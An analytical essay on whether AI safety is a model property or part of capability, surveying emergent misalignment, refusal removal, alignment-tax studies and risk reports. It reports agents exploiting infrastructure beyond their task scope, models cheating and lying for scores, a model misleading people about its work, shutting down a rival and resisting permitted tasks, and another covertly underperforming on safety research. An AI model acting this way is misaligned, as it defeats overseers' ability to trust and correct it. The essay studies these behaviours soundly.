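The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument about AI in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a harmful link. The email may contain only a reminder that a deadline is close and a link to a page with the details. Marketing departments and colleagues send emails like that every day. The harmful part is the page, and because the model isn't shown the page when it is asked to write the email, it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

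Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful depends on how somebody will use it, and that the model usually lacks this information. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious sites. They grant exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented.

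The second premise has become weaker since models began to work as agents. An agent that both writes the email and builds the fake login page has context that a model writing only the email lacked. A criminal can get around this by giving the two jobs to different agents. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model could judge intent better with extensive access to users' personal information, but that such access would create new security risks. They also concede that alignment has reduced harmful and biased outputs and made casual misuse somewhat harder.

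The best objection is that some dispositions are in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia (2026), it gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions on such subjects, while the original model gave none. In some answers it recommended that AI should enslave humanity. The users and the questions were the same, so the difference must have come from the weights.

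Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this more widely, with eight models and 13 sets of training data. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. The comparison models showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour, which rules out the prompts as the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and traces the effect to a small set of patterns in its internal activity that existed before the harmful training. Suppressing these patterns during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as high as 45.4 per cent.

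Models from different companies also differ in their dispositions. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how prone models were to unsafe choices in the same agent tasks and found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between their safety and their general quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, was among the most prone to unsafe choices, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less so.

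These results show that a disposition can be a property of a model, but not how much harm the model will do. A lorry driver's tendency to doze off is a fact about him even when he is at home, but it endangers other people only when he drives. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a related criticism of tests that treat a model's answers to questions as evidence of how an agent would behave in use. Betley's 20 per cent is a share of answers to questions, so it shouldn't be read as the share of tasks in which an agent would do damage.

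Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this. They wrote mainly about misuse and said that their argument applied less strongly to other kinds of failure. They do claim in the later essay that the main defences against misalignment are also outside the model, but this concerns where to put the remedy, and a fault in the model can be remedied outside it. Cullen (2024) replies to them in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. That seems right. A company that found Betley's disposition in its model would be foolish to rely on a filter when it could retrain the model, but retraining cannot enable a model to tell which emails are phishing.

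### Removing refusals from a model

The removal test gives different answers for different AI safeguards. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort restrictions on a model into three layers: the data it learns from, its weights, and the system around it. A filter in the surrounding system is easy to test, because an engineer can switch it off and the model works as before. If the developer left dangerous material out of the training data, there is nothing to switch off, and anyone who wanted the model to have that knowledge would have to add it.

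Refusals belong to the middle layer, since developers train models to decline certain requests. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, a user can remove most of the refusals and keep most of the model's other abilities. This is a good example for the cost view, because refusals are an addition to such a model by the removal test, at least if its task is to answer whatever the user asks.

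That example covers only one behaviour, though. A refusal is a decision not to start, so a model can lose that behaviour and still know how to do the work. Much of safety lies in how a model does work it has agreed to do. When a nurse asks a model to calculate a child's dose, the skill that makes the answer correct also keeps it from being lethal, so nobody could remove that kind of safety and keep the skill. Similarly, the refund agent has to read the policy correctly both to do its job and to avoid cheating customers.

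A model's refusals can also change separately from its other dispositions. Domingues and colleagues distinguish a model that has become more willing to grant harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon, from one that has become broadly misaligned and may tell a user to electrocute themselves when the user asked for nothing of the kind. Removing refusals need not make a model broadly misaligned, so a test that removes only refusals leaves most of the model's other dispositions unexamined.

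Some dispositions are also hard to remove. In the Qwen experiments, editing the weights after the harmful training left the misaligned disposition in place. A good disposition might be easier to remove, but this result counts against the idea that all of a model's dispositions are removable parts. One theory is that safety training changes what a model does without fully changing what is underneath. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) regard this as an unsettled hypothesis about particular models and particular kinds of training.

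The specification test gives a different result for refusals, and the result again depends on who writes the specification. A hospital that wants an assistant for the public would probably require it to refuse to help a patient take an overdose, and a model stripped of its refusals would not meet that requirement. A person who downloads the same model to run at home can specify that it answer everything. The developer of an open-weight model cannot make that person follow the hospital's specification.

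## The argument that safety is part of capability, and its critics

If a system's specification determines what is part of the system, those who hold that safety is part of capability need a reason why safety belongs in the specification of AI systems generally. They argue roughly as follows.

1. A capability is the power to do what somebody wants done.
2. What people want done includes not causing certain harms along the way.
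3. So a system that causes those harms lacks the capability.

Many people who accept this also conclude that work on making AI more capable will make it safer. This conclusion needs a further argument, and much of the criticism is aimed at it.

### Kohli's seat belt and Russell's bridge

The best-known version of this argument comes from a podcast interview with Pushmeet Kohli, who led a DeepMind team working on safe and robust machine learning. In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) introduce his view by observing that keeping a bridge up is central to the whole project, so nobody leaves it to a few specialists. They say Kohli thinks the same of research that makes AI reliable.

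Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, brought up the bridge example and said he couldn't remember where he had heard it. Kohli agreed with it. It resembles a remark by Stuart Russell, co-author of the most popular AI textbook, that civil engineers talk about building bridges and see no need to add that the bridges shouldn't fall down. According to Wiblin and Harris, Russell has suggested that researchers could drop the phrase "AI safety research" if Kohli is correct.

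Kohli said that many people see safety work as a tax, but he thinks it helps the organisation that does it. He compared it to wearing a seat belt. A driver will almost certainly complete a one-kilometre trip without a belt, but is more likely to complete a trip around the world with one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each kilometre carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of a crash that would kill a driver without a belt, and that a belt halves the chance of dying. Over one kilometre, the belt improves the chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points. Over the 40,000 kilometres around the equator, a driver without a belt has a 45 per cent chance of finishing and a driver with one has a 67 per cent chance. The same belt can therefore be an optional extra on a short trip but a large part of the ability to complete a long one. This matters for AI agents because developers are giving them longer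 and longer jobs.

Kohli also gave a reason to think that people want more than they write down. He described machine learning as a translation service that turns a description of the behaviour somebody wants into a system that is supposed to have it. The description is usually a set of examples, which is always incomplete. An image classifier can be very accurate on ordinary pictures but label a school bus an ostrich after somebody alters the picture slightly. The specification didn't rule out this mistake, but anyone who wanted a classifier wanted it to get the bus right. For Kohli, this kind of safety problem is the old problem of whether a system generalises beyond its examples.

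He said that how much care a system needs depends on the context, and he thought it was fine for an experiment or a proof of concept to do without it.

The December 2025 essay *Alignment is capability* goes further and treats the two as the same, arguing that a model that misses what people mean is less capable.

### Understanding what people want without trying to do it

The first premise combines being able to do something with being willing to do it. A locksmith's ability to open any door in the street doesn't depend on whether the residents want their doors opened.

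Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of the technique that trains language models on human ratings, raised this problem when the same podcast asked him about Kohli's interview. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces the exchange. Christiano agreed that getting AI to do what people want is tightly linked to making it more capable. He also thought researchers would more likely than not find a good solution.

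Christiano disagreed with Kohli about communication. Kohli had compared specifying a task for a machine to explaining it to another person. Christiano replied that this is mostly a problem of capability, because a system that could predict when he would be happy with its work would already know what he wanted. Developers have to solve that problem to make their products useful. He was worried about a system that understands very well what he wants but isn't trying to help him get it.

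The refund agent could fail in either way. If it pays too many refunds because it misreads the policy, a more capable model will probably do better. If it reads the policy correctly but pays everyone because the shop scores it on customer satisfaction, a more capable model may just get higher scores.

Something like the second case has now happened with real agents. The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) quotes the reasoning of OpenAI agents that carried out unauthorised activity. The agents understood the limit on their task, noting that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but went ahead because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

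The article's conclusion is closer to the constitutive view. It argues that the laboratories are producing a "distorted" intelligence, not one that is too advanced, by training models on crude measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores. On this account, an agent that cheats is badly made, and the remedy is to build narrower systems with better measures.

Christiano also blames training on scores, but is much more worried about what comes next. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, a more capable model could be harder to correct because it would be better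 at hiding the fault.

Defenders of the constitutive view can reply that a buyer pays for willingness as well as skill. An accountant who knows the tax rules but ignores them is no use to a client, and the client won't care whether the problem is ability or character. This reply is fair and rescues the premise, but "capability" then covers both skill and willingness, and progress in one may not bring progress in the other.

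They can also point out that some apparent misalignment is misunderstanding. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* discusses an experiment in which a model could make an insider trade. The rate of insider trading fell to nearly zero when the instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, and rose to nearly 100 per cent when they strongly encouraged it. The post argues that the model had been guessing how to balance helpfulness against harm, and that more capable models will probably guess better.

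A rough way to tell the two apart is therefore to state the rule clearly and see whether the behaviour stops. It stopped in the insider-trading experiment, whereas the OpenAI agents already knew they were outside their task. The method won't always work, because a model may follow a rule only when it expects to be checked. It is also hard to apply to a model's account of its own work. A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The reader added that recognising the lack of a capability is itself a capability, which current models mostly don't have.

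Lying raises a related difficulty for the claim that alignment and capability are identical. In an online discussion of *Alignment is capability*, a commenter called GavCo, apparently its author, argued that a model that could not deceive at all would be severely limited. For example, it couldn't play Among Us, a game where some players must lie about who they are. GavCo distinguished this skill from deceptive alignment, in which a model fakes good values during training, and saw no plausible way for today's training to encourage a model to fake all of its values.

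Another commenter, godelski, replied that human raters can't penalise a mistake they don't notice, so training rewards convincing falsehoods along with true answers. Godelski compared this to marking a maths test only on the final answers, which misses errors that cancel out.

That reply explains how training can reward deception, but it falls well short of explaining a model that fakes its entire character. GavCo's own point is a stronger objection to the claim that alignment and capability are identical. If a capable model needs to be able to lie, then its alignment depends on when it lies, and making it better at lying won't make it better at choosing when to do so.

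### Failures that don't hurt sales

The second premise is about what people want, which a company learns mainly from what they buy and complain about. Christiano therefore distinguished between failures that immediately stop a system from being useful or making money and failures that could damage civilisation's long-term future. The two kinds overlap, but he thought the most important long-run problems were different from the ones companies must solve to sell their products.

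A bridge collapse is a failure of both safety and capability. It kills people and makes the bridge useless, and everyone knows which bridge failed. The seat belt is also an easy case, because the driver who doesn't wear one is the person who gets hurt. Flattery is a harder case, because a company that trains a chatbot on user approval may get one that tells people what they want to hear, and few of them will reject it.

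Christiano concluded that people who care about the long run have to be selective about what they work on. He distinguished work that mainly changes when things become possible from work that changes the direction of development. If all AI work increased in proportion, everything would happen sooner but the direction would stay the same. Measured by its effect on direction, the average piece of AI work contributes nothing to alignment, almost by definition.

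Christiano thought ordinary product work could still help with safety, because people who care about making a product robust would make many small decisions that help. He was enthusiastic about the Kohli team's work on searching for a system's worst failures and proving that certain failures can't occur, which he considered valuable for both products and the long run. He also said he would accept a world with twice as many machine learning researchers if half of them really cared about the long term.

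*A note about differential technological development* rejects the common defence that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. In its simplified model, the scarce resource is serial time, meaning years of work in which each step depends on the last. For example, suppose alignment needs 25 years of such work and human-level AI is 26 years away. A project that solves many side problems in alignment but brings AI two years closer leaves only 24 years for the 25 years of work. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps can't be done in parallel or sped up, which is harder to defend now that AI does a growing share of research.

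Defenders of the constitutive view can answer Christiano by including protection against the long-run harms in the specification. If buyers don't ask for it, a regulator can require it, as regulators do with clean exhaust. Russell seems to hold a position like this. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he said in December 2025 that safe, aligned AI was possible but that the world wouldn't get it without regulation. He thought companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to levels people accept from nuclear reactors.

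So the bridge comparison is better read as a claim about how AI developers should act than as a description of how they do. Someone can believe that developers *should* regard an unsafe system as unfinished and still expect most of them to sell it anyway.

### Why a special case can need its own work

The researcher Leo Gao disputes the practical conclusion in a short post called *the special case fallacy*. He argues that even if being safe is a special case of being capable, it doesn't follow that working on capability in general is a good way to achieve safety. Going to the moon is a special case of getting far from the earth, and a ladder gets a person further from the earth, but nobody should work on ladders to reach the moon.

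Gao adds that the two kinds of work can conflict. Engineers working on a model's average performance compete for resources with those working on its worst-case performance, so a gain in one generally means giving up some of the other. Gao's example is that making neural networks more robust against deliberately misleading inputs usually makes them less capable.

One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has independent dimensions. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space of numbers. In two dimensions, it can store two concepts at right angles without interference. If it stores five, evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring concepts are 72 degrees apart, and an absent concept registers at 31 per cent of full strength when only one neighbour is present, since cos 72° is about 0.31. That may be faint enough to ignore, but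 an attacker who activates both neighbours at once can raise it to 62 per cent. The three extra concepts help the network on most inputs but make it vulnerable to this kind of attack.

The trade-off applies to a network of a given size, so worst-case performance doesn't necessarily deteriorate as networks grow. A larger network may have the capacity to improve both average and worst-case performance. But the developer still has to decide how much of the extra capacity to use for rare cases, and an average score gives little reason to use any.

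This criticism applies less to Kohli than his hosts' summary suggests. His team worked on safety directly instead of waiting for better average performance to produce it. It built programs that search for the inputs on which a system does worst, using each result to choose the next test, and it tried to prove things about whole ranges of inputs at once. Nobody can check an infinite number of inputs one by one, but a few equations can enclose them, just as, in Kohli's example, six planes enclose every point in a room. This work took a specialised team, and DeepMind had a second team for the safety of more advanced AI. A firm can regard safety as part of ordinary engineering and still employ people who specialise in it.

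A defender of the constitutive view can therefore accept Gao's point and keep the definition. If the specification requires a classifier to withstand altered pictures, then withstanding them is a capability, and the developer has to balance two capabilities, as car makers do with speed and fuel consumption. But the defender can't claim that all work on capability will help with the rare cases.

One reply to Gao's post argues, in what it presents as a stronger objection, that making a model better at pursuing arbitrary goals won't make it safe unless somebody also gets better at steering it. Another reply suggests that alignment research should now look far more like capabilities research. The two views are compatible, since alignment researchers could use the methods of capabilities research without sharing its aims.

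*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives a reason to expect the gap to persist. Training favours simple solutions, and general intelligence is a simple solution to many tasks, so a model that acts smart in training tends to act smart elsewhere. According to the post, acting in line with human values carries over less, and this isn't mainly because models misunderstand what their supervisors want. A model has to be good at maths to pass a hard maths test, but it may be able to pass a test of good behaviour just by behaving well during the test.

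### Safety by taking abilities away

Some safety measures are meant to make a system less capable. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat "capability control" as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment means following human intentions and values, which depend on the situation, while capability control sets hard limits that apply in every situation, including when someone is trying to get around them.

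Their example is detailed practical guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal. A model with a hard limit gives this to nobody, while a model that relies on context might give some of it to someone who claims to be teaching a class. Attackers have often presented harmful requests as educational.

This fits awkwardly with the claim that safety is a capability, because the safety consists of something the system can't do. A defender might reply that a safe is useful because it doesn't open for burglars. But the best safe still opens for its owner, and Siddiqui and colleagues don't trust a model to tell legitimate users from malicious ones. For the most dangerous requests, they would rather the model be unable to help anyone.

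The owner then loses something too, because knowledge of virology helps people develop vaccines as well as weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that removing the dangerous uses while keeping the core knowledge that harmless work needs is hard. They conjecture that hard limits, rather than alignment itself, cause most of the alignment tax, especially the loss of performance. They cite models that refuse harmless requests because of their safety limits, not because they can't follow what the user wants.

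If this is right, the two camps may be generalising from different kinds of safety work. Teaching a model to follow intentions would mostly add to what it can do for its users, while hard limits would mostly reduce it. This is still a conjecture. Developers usually train for both at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a given loss.

The paper considers the objection that a perfectly aligned model would decline dangerous requests by itself, making hard limits redundant. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that alignment depends on context, which attackers can manipulate, so a limit is needed in case alignment fails. That is a good reason to put hard limits on present models, but it hardly applies to a perfectly aligned one, which presumably wouldn't be fooled.

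Another objection is that removing a dangerous ability from a large model is futile, because the model's knowledge is too interconnected to cut out one ability cleanly. The model may also use the harmless facts that remain to work out what was removed. Defenders of removal reply that it is still worthwhile if recovering the ability takes a lot of resources, since most attackers have limited resources.

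### Whether more capable models behave better

Safety and capability could rise together even if they are different things. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability, and warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

Both camps can cite that result, one to argue that safety comes with capability and the other to argue that the safety benchmarks were actually measuring capability. The correlation is consistent with both readings. A test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, for instance, is partly a test of what the model knows. *PropensityBench*, which tested whether agents make unsafe choices, later found almost no correlation with general quality. Perhaps capability helps most where safety depends on knowing the right answer, and less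 where the model knows it but has an incentive to choose another.

More recent assessments are fairly positive about everyday behaviour. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models had become more aligned as they became more capable, on several measures, including compliance with their developers' written specifications. He called the graphs fake because they illustrated his intuitions rather than independent data. He also thought the improvement wasn't keeping up with the higher stakes, and that models were still far from reliable and secure enough for the most serious uses.

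It is also getting harder to tell how well models behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on one of its tests also tended to behave better in real use. But more capable models are better at noticing that a situation is artificial. Noticing this doesn't always make them behave better in tests. Models that often reasoned about what the test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

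Harm can rise even as a model's error rate falls. As the blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos*, people will give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less, so the most aligned model so far can also be the one whose failures are most dangerous. Suppose a new model causes harm in 1 task in 4,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the old one, but each harmful mistake does ten times as much damage because the work is more important. The expected harm per task is then two and a half times what it was.

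Anthropic's own rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's assessment. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) attributes the change largely to how models behaved in controlled tests designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. Claude Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work, and when several agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival. It also resisted some permitted tasks because it judged them harmful. Anthropic was concerned that a model acting on its own judgement is harder to predict, even though an observer might call that resistance safe.

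METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

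This is a problem for anyone who expects safety to come with capability. A dog that can't open the garden gate stays off the road, but that doesn't show it has learned about traffic, and a dog clever enough to open the gate would be in more danger. If METR is right, part of today's safety comes from what systems can't yet do, and further progress will remove that part.

The review is a judgement rather than a measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the company's review.

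A newer model can also develop a fault that its predecessor didn't have. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi describes such a case, in which OpenAI found that the model did worse on work presented as safety research.

Some researchers have nevertheless become less worried. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. He found current models more aligned than he had expected. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought existing strategies would be enough, partly because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, so he quit a job in AI safety.

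Others accept that current models are mostly well aligned but doubt that this will last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. His colleague Jan Leike told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models weren't yet really superhuman. People can check most of what a model does today. Once they can't, its good behaviour on work they can check will be weaker evidence of how it behaves on the rest.

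### Harms that somebody has named and will notice

The constitutive argument works well when a harm is listed in the specification and the user notices it. If the shop's rules forbid paying the same refund twice, an agent that does so can't do the job the shop bought it for. The shop will see the missing money in its accounts, complain to the supplier and perhaps switch to another. The supplier has to fix the fault to keep the customer, and the fix makes the agent both safer and more capable.

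Naming the harm makes it true that the agent lacks the capability, while noticing the harm gives somebody a reason to act.

| What the refund agent does | Does the specification forbid it? | Will the shop notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the same refund twice | Yes | Yes, in its accounts |
| Sends one customer's address to another | Yes, if the shop thought of it | Only if somebody complains |
| Refuses refunds that customers are owed | Not in the checker's rules | Rarely, because many customers give up |

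If the shop has forbidden the agent to disclose addresses, an agent that leaks them lacks the capability the shop specified, but the supplier could sell it for years before anyone found out. Wrongful refusals are a bigger problem for the argument that safety is part of capability, because the checker's rules don't count them as errors and the shop saves money on each one. If the shop scores the agent on how little it pays out, a more capable agent may learn to refuse the customers who are least likely to complain.

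## What safety training and safeguards cost AI models

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it worse at mathematics. This loss is one form of the alignment tax, which researchers often call a safety tax when the training is mainly about harmful requests. It seems to be the best evidence for the view that safety is an added cost, because one would expect safety training to improve a model if safety were part of capability. Measured losses range from half of a model's reasoning score to nothing, and a few models have improved. Much of this variation comes from differences in what each team compared the safer model with.

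### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates three kinds of tax. Most of its examples come from OpenAI, where Leike then worked, especially from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the extra effort and money, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 per cent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
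- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and had fallen to about three by the time Leike wrote, because OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

He proposes measuring the performance tax in computing. If an aligned model matches the unaligned one only by writing two answers to every question and keeping the better one, it uses twice as much computing, so the tax is 100 per cent. In his second example, the model needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and he multiplies four by 10 per cent to get a tax of 40 per cent. By the method of his first example, which counts only the extra computing, the tax should be 30 per cent. Out of 100 tasks, 90 need one answer each and ten need four, which makes 130 answers instead of 100.

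This conversion gives a manager a figure to put in a budget, but it only works if somebody can tell which answer is better. Comparing answers is easy for code that comes with tests but hard for medical advice. Generating more answers also has to raise the chance of getting a good one, and it doesn't if the model has learned to refuse a certain harmless question every time.

How much a tax matters depends on what it applies to. Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive for a product with close competitors. But suppose a developer uses AI for alignment research, and the computing would normally cost 1 per cent as much as developing the new model. A tax of 1,000 per cent would raise that to only 11 per cent.

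In some of the early measurements, OpenAI saw InstructGPT's scores fall on some question-answering and translation benchmarks after alignment training, and recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into that training. Anthropic, DeepMind and Google also studied how alignment training affects performance, and Leike notes that it sometimes raised scores on several benchmarks.

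### Large losses in reasoning models

Some of the largest recent capability losses are in reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from Alibaba's Qwen-32B-instruct, on 1,000 harmful questions paired either with short refusals or with refusals that followed a long chain of reasoning. They then tested it on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and broader maths problems (MATH500), and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 other harmful questions.

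| Model | Average on the three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The version with short refusals scored 31 percentage points lower on reasoning than the reasoning model, and the version with reasoned refusals scored 7 points lower. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax. The version with reasoned refusals still scored 16 points higher than the original Qwen model.

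Both comparisons are legitimate. A developer deciding whether to add safety training should compare the result with the reasoning model, because that is what the company would otherwise release. A customer thinking of replacing the original Qwen model would compare the new model with the original, and would get much better reasoning but nearly twice as many harmful answers.

The averages are rough because AIME24, which makes up a third of each, has only 30 problems. The fall from 40 to 13 per cent on that test amounts to eight problems. But the short refusals also cut the MATH500 score from 92 to 49 per cent, which is far too large a drop to be chance.

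Models that lost capability in safety training didn't always become safer. LIMO32B, another reasoning model built from the same Qwen model, lost 8 points on GPQA after training on reasoned refusals, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. A third model, from DeepSeek, lost only 1 point on GPQA but still gave harmful answers to 42 per cent of the questions.

The training on short refusals took only ten minutes on eight graphics processors, but it greatly reduced the model's performance. The model may have mainly learned to stop reasoning early, since every refusal in the dataset followed the same short reasoning. If so, the loss came from how the researchers taught it to refuse, not from refusal itself. The evidence is mixed, because a study cited in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that safety training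 with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

### Training methods that avoid most of the loss

Two teams have since tried to remove the tax by changing how training adjusts a model's weights. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that most improves the current objective. A step towards safety may also make the model worse at reasoning, and both teams take out the part of the step that does this.

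*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on safety and reasoning problems together. When a safety training step would harm reasoning, the method removes the harmful part, and it leaves alone any step that would help reasoning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few hundred ordinary examples to estimate which directions matter for general ability, and removes any movement along them, whether it would help or harm that ability.

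The SAVeR² paper compares reasoning models before and after safety training on five tests of maths, coding and general knowledge. The average score rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the paper reports one general test, a broad exam called MMLU, on which the score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

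The paper concludes that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. This is true of the average scores, but some individual results got worse. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 40 to 34 per cent on one of the two coding tests. It also refused 22 per cent of harmless questions that were worded to look harmful, up from 5 per cent before safety training. The researchers had specifically trained it not to refuse harmless questions, and without this step it refused 48 per cent.

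The second team started with an ordinary instruction-following model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 64.3 per cent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. It scored 51.9 after two stages of standard safety training and 64.0 with the team's method, which therefore recovered nearly all of the loss. On MMLU, the method did slightly worse than standard training, lowering the score from 73.5 to 70.6 rather than 72.1. The method recovered a smaller share of the IFEval loss for Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, whose score fell from 67.3 to 43.3 with standard training and to 57.7 with the method.

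The paper's headline figure, an "average gain", rose from 34 to 43 per cent on the Qwen model. This figure doesn't measure the tax, because it combines scores for safety and usefulness, and a large improvement in safety can hide a loss of ability. The paper advises readers to look at the separate benchmarks.

The method also takes longer. In the team's comparison, standard training took 1 hour 49 minutes, the new method took 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general training data, the remedy OpenAI used for InstructGPT, took more than four hours. In Leike's terms, the developer accepts a higher development tax to reduce the performance tax. This is usually worthwhile for a widely used product, because the developer pays for training once, while a loss of performance would affect users every day.

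### Teaching good behaviour during pretraining

Most safety training happens after a model has learned nearly everything it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) started earlier, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of these models, about 1 per cent of the training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. The baseline model had the same design and was trained on the same ordinary web text, but without these documents.

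The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The baseline chose the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9 per cent. On scenarios from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 40 and 6 per cent. The difference remained after later safety training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 and 9 per cent.

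After that training, the baseline averaged 0.49 on seven tests of general ability. The model that had seen the documents throughout averaged 0.45, and two versions that saw them only near the end averaged 0.47. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. The gaps on some individual tests were larger. The model that saw the documents throughout scored 0.55 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 0.66 for the baseline. The two late versions scored 0.47 on MMLU, compared with the baseline's 0.53.

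Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, too much for the team to repeat runs with different random starting points. Some of the differences of two to four points may therefore be due to chance. The fall in misaligned choices is much too large to be chance, but it was measured by having the model pick the better of two written options, which is very different from behaving well as an agent.

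### Unequal costs across languages

All of these tests were mainly in English. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) asked whether speakers of other languages lose more. They compared four open-weight models with copies whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, which is in effect the removal test. They asked the original models and the edited copies harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" in a language is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5-mini preferred the edited copy's answer.

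For Google's Gemma-3, the cost was on average 19.3 percentage points higher in the other five languages than in English. It was 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5, about the same for Llama-3.3 (0.6 points higher), and 10.3 points lower for Qwen3. The paper's summary says the cost is consistently higher for people who use other languages, but it was clearly higher for only two of the four models.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that often fails to take effect outside English. Their own test with harmful requests offers limited support for this explanation, because the original Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to between 3 and 10 per cent of the requests in every language, with English in the middle.

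The disadvantage in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 is more robust. Because the judge may favour longer answers, the researchers also compared only answers of similar length, and the disadvantage shrank by about 30 per cent. On questions unrelated to danger, it fell to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and vanished for Qwen2.5, so it seems to come from the safety training and not from a general weakness in those languages. Refusals explain only part of it. Often both copies answered, but the original gave fewer practical steps or covered less of the subject, a difference that counting refusals would not capture.

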